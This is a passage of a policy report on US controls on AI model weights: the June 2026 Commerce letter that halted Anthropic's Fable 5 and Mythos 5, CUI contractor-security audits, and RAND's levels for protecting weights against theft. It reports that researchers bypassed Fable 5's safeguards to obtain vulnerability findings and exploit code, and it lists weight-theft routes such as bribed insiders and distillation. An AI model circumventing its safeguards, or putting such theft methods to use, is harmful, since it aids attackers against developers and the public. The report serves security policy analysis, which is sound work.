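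The encryption rule does not change whether weights need a licence once someone decrypts them abroad. It matters most to a developer whose weights need a licence because of a letter or another entry, since it lets the company keep encrypted backups abroad without a licence.

Letting customers use a model over the internet does not normally count as exporting its weights. BIS said in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power remotely is not subject to the EAR, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). It has also long held that foreigners' use of software on an American server is not an export, provided they cannot download the software or receive its code. The November 2026 rule narrows the position on remote computing power for large data centres but leaves most of the position on software use intact.

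### How a control on weights could return

BIS could add a new entry for weights through another rule, because the Export Control Reform Act lets Commerce maintain the control list. Supporters can ask for the entry during the comment period on the November rule.

Congress could pass a law requiring such a control, or use the Congressional Review Act to cancel the November rule. Canceling the rule would presumably bring back the 2025 text, including ECCN 4E091, but it would also remove the new restrictions on remote access to chips, which many supporters of a weights control would want to keep.

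## Controlling one company's models by letter: June 2026

The Commerce Department has already controlled two AI models without putting them on the control list. On 12 June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick informed Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, that it needed a licence before any foreign person could access Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone within hours. Commerce withdrew the requirement on 30 June.

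Lutnick used an is-informed letter, which lets BIS privately tell one company that it needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, and BIS does not have to publish a draft or invite comments. BIS had often sent such letters to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular Chinese customers, sometimes as a first step towards a public rule, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee in July that a letter does not need their approval (S&P Global, 2026).

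### From launch to shutdown

On 2 June, ten days before the letter, President Trump issued the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directed agencies to set up a voluntary process for developers to give the government access to a new model up to 30 days before release, and to agree with officials on "trusted partners" who would get it early. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defence institute RUSI, says a classified threshold determines which models the process covers. Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, which criticises the shutdown, points out that the White House had said it was not imposing mandatory licensing.

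Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and separate AI systems called classifiers blocked requests that looked like attempts at hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organisations that used it to defend computer systems. The US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and others spent thousands of hours in total trying to break Fable 5's safeguards before the launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

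Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way around those safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

The two sides disagree about what happened next. A government official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. David Sacks, the White House's former lead AI adviser, said the company had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that the letter, which arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, did not explain the concern in any detail.

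Lutnick's letter covered sending the models out of the United States, moving them between or within foreign countries, and releasing them to a foreign person in the United States. The requirement was to last until BIS revised or rescinded it. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Reuters, which also saw a copy, reported that the reason was a fear that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models (carried by the Miami Herald as *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*).

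American citizens and green card holders could lawfully have kept using both models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut them off too. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access in the middle of its own tests, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026).

### What Anthropic undertook in return

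Lutnick eased the controls in a second letter on 26 June. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, to their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained subject to the controls even though it had the stronger safeguards. Easing the controls on Mythos 5 first makes sense if officials worried mainly about how many unknown people could reach the model, since Mythos 5 had a short list of approved users and Fable 5 was open to the public.

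The letter of 30 June withdrew all the controls, citing BIS's evaluation of the risks the models "now presented". Anthropic restored Fable 5 the next day. It was still consulting the government about which other partners could have Mythos 5, so officials kept some influence over access after the legal requirement ended.

Anthropic made one technical change. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, at the cost of stopping more harmless requests for help with code. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company also made four commitments to the government:

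- **Early access:** it will give officials models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, to test before a broad release.
- **Information:** it will report significant jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and patterns of misuse quickly, and share the fixes for independent testing.
- **Research:** it will provide dedicated staff and a significant amount of computing power for joint work on AI security.
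- **Common standards:** it will work towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard for all frontier developers.

Some of this continued testing that Anthropic had already been doing with the government for nearly two years. None of the four commitments deals with where Anthropic stores its weights, who can copy them or how it would detect a theft.

### Whether the danger justified the order

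Anthropic had supplied much of the government's argument. It had described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 had the same abilities behind its safeguards, and Anthropic had deployed it to hundreds of millions of people. Anyone who found a broad way around those safeguards would have had something close to Mythos 5, and a foreign intelligence officer could open an account as easily as anyone else.

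The administration said it first asked for a voluntary fix and acted only after Anthropic refused. Sacks said the bypass gave access to a working cyber weapon and that the company had put its consumer product ahead of safety. The official who spoke to Axios expected the restriction to last only until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps a few weeks. Kessler told Congress that the government based the decision on its evaluation of the risks, and that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of Commerce, carries out such assessments. The letter also had an effect, since the reported technique had largely stopped working by the time the models returned.

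Anthropic's strongest evidence against the order came from testing other models. It found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If these results are correct, the shutdown kept very little from attackers. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this finding, but it named the models, so the claim is fairly easy to check. Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

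These tests do not show what else the technique could have done. A more determined user might get something worse from a bypass that first turned up minor flaws. Anthropic believed the bypass was too narrow for that, and the government had not publicly explained its concern by the time of the lawsuit in late June.

More than a hundred technology and security executives asked for the ban to be lifted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers*. They argued that it had taken the best models away from the people who find and fix software flaws. This is a serious drawback for a measure meant to reduce cyberattacks, because defenders lost the models immediately while attackers could still use other models.

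Critics also suspected that the government had singled Anthropic out. In February Trump had ordered agencies to stop using its models after it refused to let the Pentagon use them for all lawful purposes, and the Pentagon then declared the company a supply chain risk (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the June letter. But Commerce lifted the controls in less than three weeks, which fits poorly with a plan to punish the company. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, allows that the letter may have reflected a legitimate cybersecurity concern, a mistake or an excessive response.

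The complaint about procedure is easier to accept, however serious the danger was. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues that the government had neither a standard way to evaluate such risks nor proportionate remedies for them. Anthropic said it supported giving the government power to block unsafe models, but under a statute with clear and fair procedures. Kessler preferred to keep the existing powers in reserve. He told the House committee that companies now knew BIS could limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the process in the June executive order. Companies therefore take part in that voluntary review under threat of restrictions.

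### The legal authority for the letter

Lutnick cited two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act authorises interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a military-intelligence user or serve a military-intelligence purpose in certain countries.

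Neither provision fit the order well. Section 744.22 concerns listed countries, including China and Russia, but the letter covered every foreign person in the world. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) found public evidence of a risk of military-intelligence use, but no precedent for a worldwide requirement based on that risk. The government could reply that a spy can use an account in an allied country, so a ban limited to China and Russia would have been easy to evade.

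Two Democratic and two Republican members of the House asked Lutnick whether Commerce had followed section 4817's requirements for public notice and interagency consultation before treating the models as an emerging technology (Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026)). Kessler later confirmed that no interagency review had taken place and said none was necessary. His explanation was about is-informed letters in general and does not clearly answer the members' question about section 4817.

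Lawyers called the letter novel because it treated a model as the controlled item and remote access to that model as an export. The 2025 rule had covered only weights, had not restricted customers' online access, and had exempted most foreign employees.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things that Commerce might have been trying to control. The table combines that analysis with the objections in Mayer Brown's alert and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*

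| What would count as exported | The argument for control | The difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| **The weights** | They are the technology itself | Customers never receive them, so the control would reach only transfers and foreign staff |
| **The model's answers** | An answer may contain information needed to make or use a controlled item, such as hacking software | The letter named two models, without naming any type of answer or any controlled item |
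| **Use of the running model** | Someone who collects enough answers can train a rival model on them | BIS had long treated remote use of software as outside the EAR |

The dispute was mainly about remote use, because that was what customers lost in the shutdown. The letter departed from BIS's long-held view that remote use is not an export. The cloud industry had relied on three advisory opinions stating that view, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, and Mayer Brown noted that all three were still on the BIS website in June 2026.

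Congress also appeared to think that BIS lacked this power. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS regulate remote access to items subject to the EAR. The bill was still pending when Lutnick wrote to Anthropic. This evidence is not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to remove doubt about a power an agency already has, and only one chamber had voted for the bill.

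For foreign users inside the United States, the government also had to show that Anthropic was "releasing" technology to them. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that a theoretical chance to obtain technology is not a release. A person who uses Fable 5 through a website sees its answers but not its weights, architecture or code.

The government's best reply concerns distillation, the training of one model on another's answers. Anthropic has itself warned that Chinese laboratories such as DeepSeek extracted abilities from its models this way. If enough questions can reproduce a valuable part of a model, access begins to resemble a slow transfer of technology. Harvard Law Review responds with a comparison to object code, which the deemed export rule does not cover even though an engineer can sometimes use it to reconstruct a program's source code. The comparison favours Anthropic but does not decide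 the matter, because BIS expressly excluded object code and has never written an exclusion for AI models.

Commerce had other options, though none was clearly safer. The Treasury's sanctions already restrict some cloud services to Russia, but the statute behind them bars controls on "informational materials", which might include a model's answers. Mayer Brown suggested that BIS could publish a temporary classification for models above a stated technical limit. Other developers would then at least have known what the government considered dangerous.

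The November 2026 rule on remote access to chips did not adopt the letter's reasoning about remote use of a model.

### *Legion LegalTech v. United States*

One of Anthropic's customers, Legion LegalTech, challenged the letter in court. Anthropic was not a party to the suit. Legion, based in San Jose, California, makes drafting and case-management tools for lawyers and had built its platform on Anthropic's models. Some of its programmers were Canadians working in Canada. On 23 June, Legion sued in the federal court in Washington, asking the court to set the letter aside and to issue a preliminary injunction stopping its enforcement in the meantime.

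According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the Export Control Reform Act and the sanctions statute. Legion also argued that Commerce had violated the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make decisions. It called the harm to its business "existential" because competitors would pull ahead while it waited.

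Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Spencer Fane, the firm that represented Legion. The suit therefore produced no ruling on whether remote use of a model is an export, and BIS could make the same claim in another letter. A developer that challenged such a letter would have to comply or risk penalties while it sued, and the controls might again end before a judge ruled.

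### What the letter did for the weights

The letter restricted moving weights more strictly than ECCN 4E091 did. HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports that the letter's terms covered sending the models abroad "in any manner". Anthropic would have needed a licence to put a new copy on its own server in London, however well it protected the building. The letter took effect in an afternoon, whereas exporters had four months to prepare for the 2025 rule. Nobody needed a security clearance, and Anthropic did not have to hand its weights to the government.

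The letter was prompted by officials' worry that people would misuse a model through its ordinary interface, and shutting off that interface dealt with the worry directly. Theft was a separate problem. The weights stayed on Anthropic's servers throughout, and the letter set no requirements for encryption, monitoring or guards. A hacker who could break into those servers on 11 June could presumably still do so on 13 June. BIS imposes this kind of requirement on the company it informs, so the letter probably created no new offence for a thief.

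The ban on foreign employees may have reduced the number of insiders who could copy the weights. But it excluded people by immigration status, without any evidence about them, and did not change any American employee's access. Rozenshtein noted that it might also exclude some researchers needed to repair the safeguards. Commerce lifted the ban for Mythos 5 after two weeks, which suggests that it did not see Anthropic's foreign staff as the main danger.

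BIS could protect weights better by using a letter to require a licence, with a storage standard as a condition of granting it. The deemed export rule covers foreign employees in the United States, so a developer that depended on them would have reason to also accept the condition for its American sites, which ECCN 4E091 never covered. BIS would need to show that the weights are technology under the EAR, which is an easier argument than the one about remote access. It would also have to send a letter to every developer with a comparable model, because a thief could otherwise target a company that had not received one.

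## How well contractors have protected CUI

Since 2016, the Defense Department has required contractors that hold CUI to follow NIST SP 800-171, so the CUI rules have their longest record in the defence industry. For most of that time, companies vouched for their own compliance. Government auditors who checked a few dozen of them kept finding the same basic failures, such as weak passwords and unfixed software flaws.

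### What government auditors found

According to GAO's *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), the department created CMMC in response to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019). The auditors picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors with defence contracts worth at least $1 million. They dropped 17 because their contracts had expired, involved no CUI, or kept the CUI on government computers. They assessed the other nine and revisited a tenth company from an earlier audit.

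All nine audited companies had deficiencies, including missing multi-factor authentication, poor protection of CUI on removable drives, and access beyond what people's jobs required. Because the auditors did not choose the companies at random, the result does not mean that every contractor fell short. They also tested only the requirements they considered most critical, so the audit cannot show how many companies met all 110 requirements.

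The department also performed poorly. Its contracting offices did not check a company's security before awarding a contract and did not always know which contracts involved CUI. The auditors concluded that the department did not know how much of its information contractors held. An agency that tracked model weights this poorly would not know how many copies existed or where they were.

Uncertainty over what counts as CUI was still a problem in 2026, when the Small Business Administration's Office of Advocacy called it the "most frequently cited concern" among small businesses, according to Secureframe's *CMMC News 2026* (2026).

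The 2019 auditors also found classified information on one contractor's unclassified systems. The information stayed on a commercial cloud and a webmail server for almost two years because neither the contractor nor the responsible agency acted promptly. Classification did not prevent this mistake, so the CUI record should be compared with how the classified system works in practice as well as its rules.

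The auditors wanted contractors to use passwords of at least 15 characters and to lock accounts after three failed attempts. The chief information officer's office refused, arguing that Part 2002, the CUI regulation, did not let the department go beyond the common standard. The auditors thought the regulation allowed stricter requirements when warranted. An official who wanted much stronger protection for model weights might meet the same objection from the department. The DoD Office of Inspector General lists two of the audit's recommendations as still open, and at least one is addressed to the chief information officer.

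By late 2023 the DoD Office of Inspector General had published five audits covering 29 contractors and helped the Justice Department investigate five more cases of suspected fraud. Its *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023) compares the results. The last column of this table applies those results to model weights.

| Weakness | Audits that found it, out of 5 | Fraud investigations that found it, out of 5 | What it could mean for weights |
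|---|---|---|---|
| **Security flaws not found or fixed in time** | 4 | 5 | An intruder gets in through a flaw the company could have closed |
| **No multi-factor authentication or strong passwords** | 4 | 2 | A stolen password may be enough to reach the files |
| **Unprotected CUI on removable drives** | 4 | Not listed | Anyone who picks up a drive can read the copy on it |
| **Activity reports not produced and reviewed** | 3 | 4 | Nobody notices a large transfer |
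| **Weak physical security** | 3 | 4 | An outsider can get near the servers |
| **No scans for malicious software** | 2 | 4 | Hostile software stays on the cluster |
| **Unused accounts left open** | 1 | 3 | A departed employee's login still works |

These figures count audits and investigations, so an audit could appear in the table because of a weakness at a single contractor. The fraud cases also began with a suspicion that something was wrong, so they probably look worse than the industry as a whole. Still, the same failures turned up over five years among weapons suppliers, universities and research firms. The five audits produced 116 recommendations on these weaknesses, and 24 were still open in October 2023, some after four years.

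The Defense Department's assessors describe similar difficulties. The Defense Industrial Base Cybersecurity Assessment Center (DIBCAC) has checked contractors against SP 800-171 for more than six years. Its head, Nick DelRosso, told Federal News Network (2026) that contractors struggle most with multi-factor authentication and FIPS-validated encryption. Validated encryption depends on a company's suppliers, and a contractor may have to replace products that do not support it.

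One of the five audits, from 2020, covered the department's AI data and technology. It assessed two contractors and led to 14 recommendations, but two companies are too few to say much about AI firms.

Frontier AI developers also differ from most of the companies in the record. According to GAO, the defence industry has about 200,000 companies, roughly three-quarters of them small businesses. A large AI developer has a security team that most of these companies could not afford, and is less likely to neglect passwords or leave old accounts open. But it also has far more machines, researchers and copies of its most valuable files to keep track of. The audits are a better guide to the security of a small contractor that fine-tunes a model for the Navy than to that of the company that trained the model.

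### The first certifications

Outside firms began certifying contractors under CMMC in early 2025, and the results look much better than those of the audits. By July 2025, contractors had passed 269 of 277 completed assessments, or 97 percent, according to ISI's *Cyber AB Monthly Data* (2025).

The number of certificates grew quickly after that:

| Date | Level 2 certifications from outside firms |
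|---|---|
| **April 2025** | 89 |
| **July 2025** | 269 |
| **February 2026** | 932, of which 36 were conditional |
| **March 2026** | 1,074 |
| **August 2026** | About 2,000 |

The February count comes from Elevate Consult, a consultancy, and the March count from Secureframe, which sells compliance software. The August estimate comes from The Cyber AB (2026), the nonprofit that accredits the assessment firms.

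The two sets of results are compatible because the companies were selected differently. Inspectors general chose which companies to audit, whereas a contractor seeking a certificate chooses its own assessment date, can pay for a practice assessment first, and can wait if it expects to fail. The pass rate therefore shows that a contractor that prepares can meet the standard, but it provides little evidence about the rest. Even 2,000 certificates amount to only about 2.5 percent of the 80,000 companies that the department expected to need one.

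GAO's 2026 review looked at how the department had planned CMMC and did not test contractors' networks. Officials told GAO that the department could waive the requirement if outside problems, such as the shortage of assessors, caused serious difficulties. GAO warned that frequent waivers could defeat the program's purpose of verifying companies' claims.

Since the department suspended mandatory outside assessments in July 2026, most of the evidence has come from companies scoring themselves. Poireault (2026), in *US Defense Contractors Admit Their CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate*, reported that those scores reached a record high that summer, but that contractors admitted doubts about their accuracy. Kovacs (2026), in *Contractors' CMMC Confidence Rises as Ability to Prove It Falls Behind*, reported similar findings from surveys by Kiteworks and CyberSheath. Both companies sell security services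 to contractors, so they benefit when contractors feel unprepared.

Some large defence companies still have their own reasons to want proof from their suppliers. In April 2026 L3Harris Missile Solutions gave suppliers that needed certification until 30 July to provide evidence of it. Secureframe notes that the July suspension did not tell such companies to drop requirements they had set for their own protection. An AI firm that joins a weapons program as a subcontractor might therefore need a certificate that the government no longer demands.

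### Thefts of unclassified defence data

In the best-known case, hackers working for the Chinese government broke into a Navy contractor's computers in January and February 2018, the Washington Post reported that June. They took 614 gigabytes of data on submarine warfare, including material on a secretive project called Sea Dragon, signals and sensor data, and an electronic warfare library. All of it was on the contractor's unclassified network, although officials said the material could be considered classified when combined.

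The break-in began within weeks of 31 December 2017, the deadline for defence contractors to meet SP 800-171 in full. It is not clear from public accounts which of the required controls the contractor had in place. The thieves removed 614 gigabytes from its network, which is more than half the size of an AI model with one terabyte of weights.

In February 2022 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency reported that Russian state-backed hackers had targeted defence contractors since at least January 2020. The hackers obtained sensitive unclassified information and export-controlled technology. In one 2021 intrusion, they took hundreds of documents about a company's products and its dealings with other countries.

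The agencies said these attackers had exploited simple passwords and systems without current security updates. Those were among the failures the inspector general's auditors had found most often, which suggests that at least some of the victims had not met the CUI requirements. The companies were cleared contractors, meaning the government had approved them to do classified work, but that approval did not protect their ordinary business networks.

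Official counts give only a rough idea of how common such thefts are. Between March 2015 and June 2018, 126 contractors reported 248 security incidents to the Defense Department, according to the 2019 audit. The total includes stolen laptops and accidental disclosures as well as attacks, but not thefts that contractors never noticed. A company that starts reviewing its logs may report more incidents even though its security has improved.

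Contractors often cannot be sure what an intruder took. In August 2026 IEH Corporation, which makes connectors for missile defence systems, disclosed that someone had broken into an employee's email account. According to Secureframe, the attacker could have read engineering documents and possibly export-controlled information, but the company found no evidence that the attacker had taken any data. Such uncertainty would be especially serious for model weights, because a thief needs only one complete copy to run the model.

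### Penalties for untrue scores

The government punishes contractors for misstating their security mainly through the False Claims Act. A company that knowingly submits a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's losses, plus a penalty for each claim. Private citizens, often employees, can sue on the government's behalf. In 2021 the Justice Department began using the act systematically against contractors that had misrepresented their cybersecurity.

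The most informative case about self-assessment is that of LOGZONE, an Alabama company that provided logistics services to the Navy. It gave itself a perfect score of 110, according to National Law Review's *LOGZONE Inc.'s $507,144 FCA Settlement* (2026). DIBCAC assessed the company in 2024 and scored it at minus 170. The lowest possible score is minus 203, so LOGZONE had lost 280 of a possible 313 points. The Department of Justice alleged that the failures lasted from May 2021 to March 2025. In June 2026, LOGZONE agreed to pay $507,144 to settle the case.

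Other defence contractors have settled over similar allegations:

- **MORSECORP** paid $4.6 million. A contracts lawyer told Defense and Munitions' *$4.6M warning shot* (2026) that the company had admitted failing to comply for years and giving itself an inaccurate score.
- **Honeywell Aerospace** agreed to pay $2,042,518 in September 2026 over one business unit's work on a defence contract, according to Shumaker's *DOJ's $2 Million Honeywell Settlement Reinforces Cybersecurity as a False Claims Act*.
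- **Aero Turbine** and its private equity owner, Gallant Capital Partners, agreed to pay $1.75 million. Mondaq notes that the settlement did not establish liability.
- **Swiss Automation**, a maker of precision parts, settled for about $420,000 over its protection of technical drawings, as Arnold & Porter's *NIST SP Standards Strike Again* (2025) reports.

Honeywell Aerospace's presence on this list suggests that a company's size does not ensure compliance. A large company may have a capable security department and still have one unit that does not meet its contract's requirements.

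The five settlements total about $9.3 million, which is little compared with the cost of training a frontier model. But damages depend on what the government lost under the contract, so an AI company with a large contract could owe much more. It could owe money even if nothing was stolen, because the offence is the false statement. SecurityInfoWatch's *DOJ Doubles Down on Contractor Cyber Compliance Scrutiny* reports that whistleblowers increasingly drive enforcement, although Foley & Lardner's *DOJ's LOGZONE Settlement Highlights FCA Risk in Cybersecurity Compliance Representations* notes that LOGZONE's case came from a government assessment.

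The threat of a lawsuit gives a contractor a stronger reason to report its score honestly than to improve its security. A company that truthfully reports poor security may lose the contract, but it has not made a false claim. The act also does not help protect weights that a developer keeps for its own business, since the developer is not asking the government to pay for protecting them.

### Whether outside assessment helps

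The Cyber AB argues that self-assessment has already failed, even though contractors risk liability under the False Claims Act. It has an interest in that conclusion because it accredits the firms that do the assessing. Its most persuasive evidence comes from its own experience. It also had to meet SP 800-171, and it told the Defense Department that its self-assessments had been less rigorous than the practice assessment and the government assessment that followed.

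It blamed a conflict of interest. The staff who assess a company's security are often responsible for it, so every gap they report to their managers can look like their own failure. An AI developer's security team would be in the same position, and might face more pressure if a low score could delay a large contract.

LOGZONE's score supports the argument, but it is only one company and hardly a typical one, since the government later pursued it for fraud. Neither example shows that assessed companies lose less data. Showing that would require comparing thefts at certified and uncertified contractors, and most certificates are less than two years old. Companies that sought certificates early were also probably more careful to begin with, which the comparison would have to take into account.

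Assessment can also direct effort towards paperwork. The Cyber AB named multi-factor authentication, limits on access, monitoring and software updates as the measures that had reduced its own risk most. It said much of the documentation had taken a lot of work and done little for security. Some of that work served only to satisfy an assessor, such as wording a risk assessment to match the standard's language. An AI contractor could spend months describing its cluster in the approved form without making the weights any harder to copy.

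Government assessors avoid the conflict of interest. The department still carries out "select government-led assessments" during the suspension, according to the DoD CIO's *About CMMC* page. The Cyber AB believes the department can't feasibly inspect the whole defence industry this way. Far fewer companies hold an advanced model's weights for the government, so DIBCAC could plausibly inspect all of them.

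## Which attackers these requirements could stop

A contractor that met every CUI requirement could probably keep amateurs and many opportunistic criminals away from a model's weights. It would have a much poorer chance of stopping a determined insider, and little chance of stopping a foreign intelligence service that made the model a priority. Export control adds another law that a thief would break, but it no longer includes any security conditions written for weights in general.

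### RAND's five security levels

Such estimates usually rely on the scale in RAND's 2024 report, which sorts attackers into five classes by the resources behind an operation. Each class has a matching security level (SL). A system at SL3, for example, can probably stop the third class of attacker and everyone weaker.

| Level | Attackers the system could probably stop | What the level adds |
|---|---|---|
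| **SL1** | Amateurs, and experienced hackers who attack at random | Basic measures such as multi-factor authentication and a log of who opened the weights |
| **SL2** | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort or have no particular target | Good industry practice across the whole company |
| **SL3** | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, well-funded terrorists and disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights without copying them |
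| **SL4** | Most routine operations by leading state hacking groups and intelligence agencies | Physically separate storage, with limits built into the hardware |
| **SL5** | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, or secure devices that do not yet exist |

The last two classes differ mainly in how high a priority the target is. A leading intelligence agency can run more than 100 SL4-type operations a year, but it saves its best people and tools for a handful of targets.

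RAND interviewed 32 experts from national security agencies, the security industry and AI companies, among others. It listed 38 ways to steal weights, in nine groups. Some are ordinary, such as guessing a password or attacking software that nobody has updated. Others take money and patience, such as bribing an engineer, getting a spy hired, or tampering with equipment before delivery. The experts estimated how likely each class of attacker would be to succeed with each method in a single operation. Eight of the methods were probably beyond the three weaker classes but feasible for states, and a company needs defences against those eight only if it wants to reach SL4 or SL5.

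Strong protection against one method of attack does not make up for weak protection against another. Even if a company encrypts its main storage, an attacker can steal the model from a forgotten copy on a poorly configured server. One of RAND's examples is a 2023 news report that Microsoft's AI researchers had accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, many times the size of a large model.

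The levels are based on expert judgement, not on tests at real AI companies. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND warned that its estimates may be too optimistic for defenders, because most of the advanced state attacks known to its national security experts never became public. The experts were also asked to consider only a single operation, and a state can improve its odds by trying more than once.

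In 2024 RAND considered SL5, the highest security level on its scale, impossible to achieve. Protecting weights as strictly as the most restricted Top Secret information was only one of the measures it listed as necessary, so classified-grade security alone would not be enough.

### The CUI requirements on RAND's scale

RAND lists NIST SP 800-171, "or equivalent", among its measures for SL3. Complying with the standard does not by itself put a contractor at SL3, because it is one of about 40 entries for that level, which also includes everything in SL1 and SL2.

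RAND did not compare the standard with its own list of measures item by item, so the ratings in the next table are the author's own. They assume a contractor that complies fully with Revision 2 and does nothing more. "Met" means compliance would ordinarily satisfy RAND's measure, and "absent" means no requirement calls for the measure.

| Area | SL2 | SL3 | SL4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Storage** | Absent: weights only on servers, never on laptops | Absent: a few centrally managed locations, on machines with no less secure use | Absent: a setup physically separate from other systems |
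| **Copies and outgoing data** | Partly met: find or block stray copies | Absent: interfaces that keep staff from copying the weights | Absent: a hardware limit on everything that leaves |
| **Encryption** | Partly met: 256-bit encryption, with keys in a management system | No major addition | Absent: confidential computing |
| **Access** | Partly met: relevant staff only, with hardware security keys | Partly met: two people approve changes to sensitive code | Absent: a waiting period, such as 24 hours, before such changes |
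| **Insider screening** | No screening in RAND's list | Partly met: background checks, then screening every six months for people with access | Absent: a reliability program like the one for nuclear weapons staff |
| **Suppliers and hardware** | Absent: a security review of every supplier | Absent: equipment only from makers the company has reviewed | Absent: a source-code audit of all hardware |
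| **Physical security** | Met: a guarded data centre and a visitor log | Partly met: two locked doors or checkpoints on every route, and regular sweeps | Absent: further approval even for two people entering together, and no phones nearby |
| **Software** | Partly met: security updates within 7 to 21 days | Partly met: critical updates within 2 to 7 days | Partly met: only approved programs can run |
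| **Break-in tests** | Absent: a test by an accredited outside firm | Absent: an elite team with employee logins and the system's design | Absent: repeated attempts to smuggle the weights out |

On this reading, Revision 2 covers nearly all of SL1, a good part of SL2, some of SL3 and very little of SL4. A compliant contractor would probably fall between SL1 and SL2. It could fill most of the SL2 gaps cheaply, for instance by forbidding copies of the weights on laptops and hiring a firm to attempt a break-in.

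The pattern makes sense because the standard was written for CUI, which is mostly documents that people need to read, send and store in many places. Weights are a few very large files that hardly anyone needs to read directly, so a developer can restrict access to them in ways that would make ordinary office work impossible. RAND's higher security levels depend on such restrictions.

#### Central storage and limits on outgoing data

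At SL3, the weights stay in a few managed locations and researchers cannot make their own copies. RAND suggests that no more than 20 people should be able to copy the full weights, and that several people should approve each copy.

Researchers still need to work on the model, and RAND describes several ways to let them. They can use a small set of programs that the security team has reviewed, such as one that accepts text and returns an answer. The review has to be thorough, because someone could extract all the weights by repeatedly running a program that reads one at a time. Alternatively, researchers can run any code on a server that returns very little data (400 kilobytes an hour in RAND's example), or work freely in a room with no network connection and no way to carry storage devices in or out. Many existing tools for debugging models and studying their inner workings would not meet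 any of these conditions, because they need full access to the weights.

SP 800-171 has no equivalent. A researcher with a good reason to open the weights may read the whole file, and the contractor complies as long as it has approved, protected and logged the access. For a model, this is the most serious gap in the table, because an authorised insider, or a hacker using that person's account, could take all the weights at once.

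Some of RAND's 38 attack methods do not require a break-in. A customer can send a model enough questions to work out part of its weights, or train another model on the answers. At SL3, a developer limits how fast one account can use the model and watches for suspicious patterns across accounts, but the CUI standard leaves these measures up to the company.

#### Confidential computing, hardware and buildings

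Confidential computing protects weights while a chip is using them. The chip decrypts them inside a sealed area that runs only code audited and signed in advance, and only the model's answers leave that area. Even an administrator with full control of the server cannot read the weights. The experts RAND interviewed overwhelmingly agreed that this would be a major improvement. In mid-2024, however, the technology was not ready for production use on AI chips and did not yet resist physical tampering. SP 800-171 permits unencrypted weights in memory, so a contractor does not need confidential computing to comply.

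Revision 2 also has no requirements for choosing secure hardware or checking suppliers. For SL4, RAND calls for an audit of the code in every device and singles out network cards and AI chips as a particularly large gap. Few developers acting alone could demand such an audit from a chip maker. The supply chain requirements in Revision 3 would help with the simpler measures at SL2 and SL3, but defence contracts still use Revision 2.

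The CUI standard is strongest on physical security. Its measures there would stop a casual intruder, but they do not address an intelligence agency that can eavesdrop on the electrical signals a server gives off or hide a device in the building during a repair.

#### What CMMC Level 3 would change

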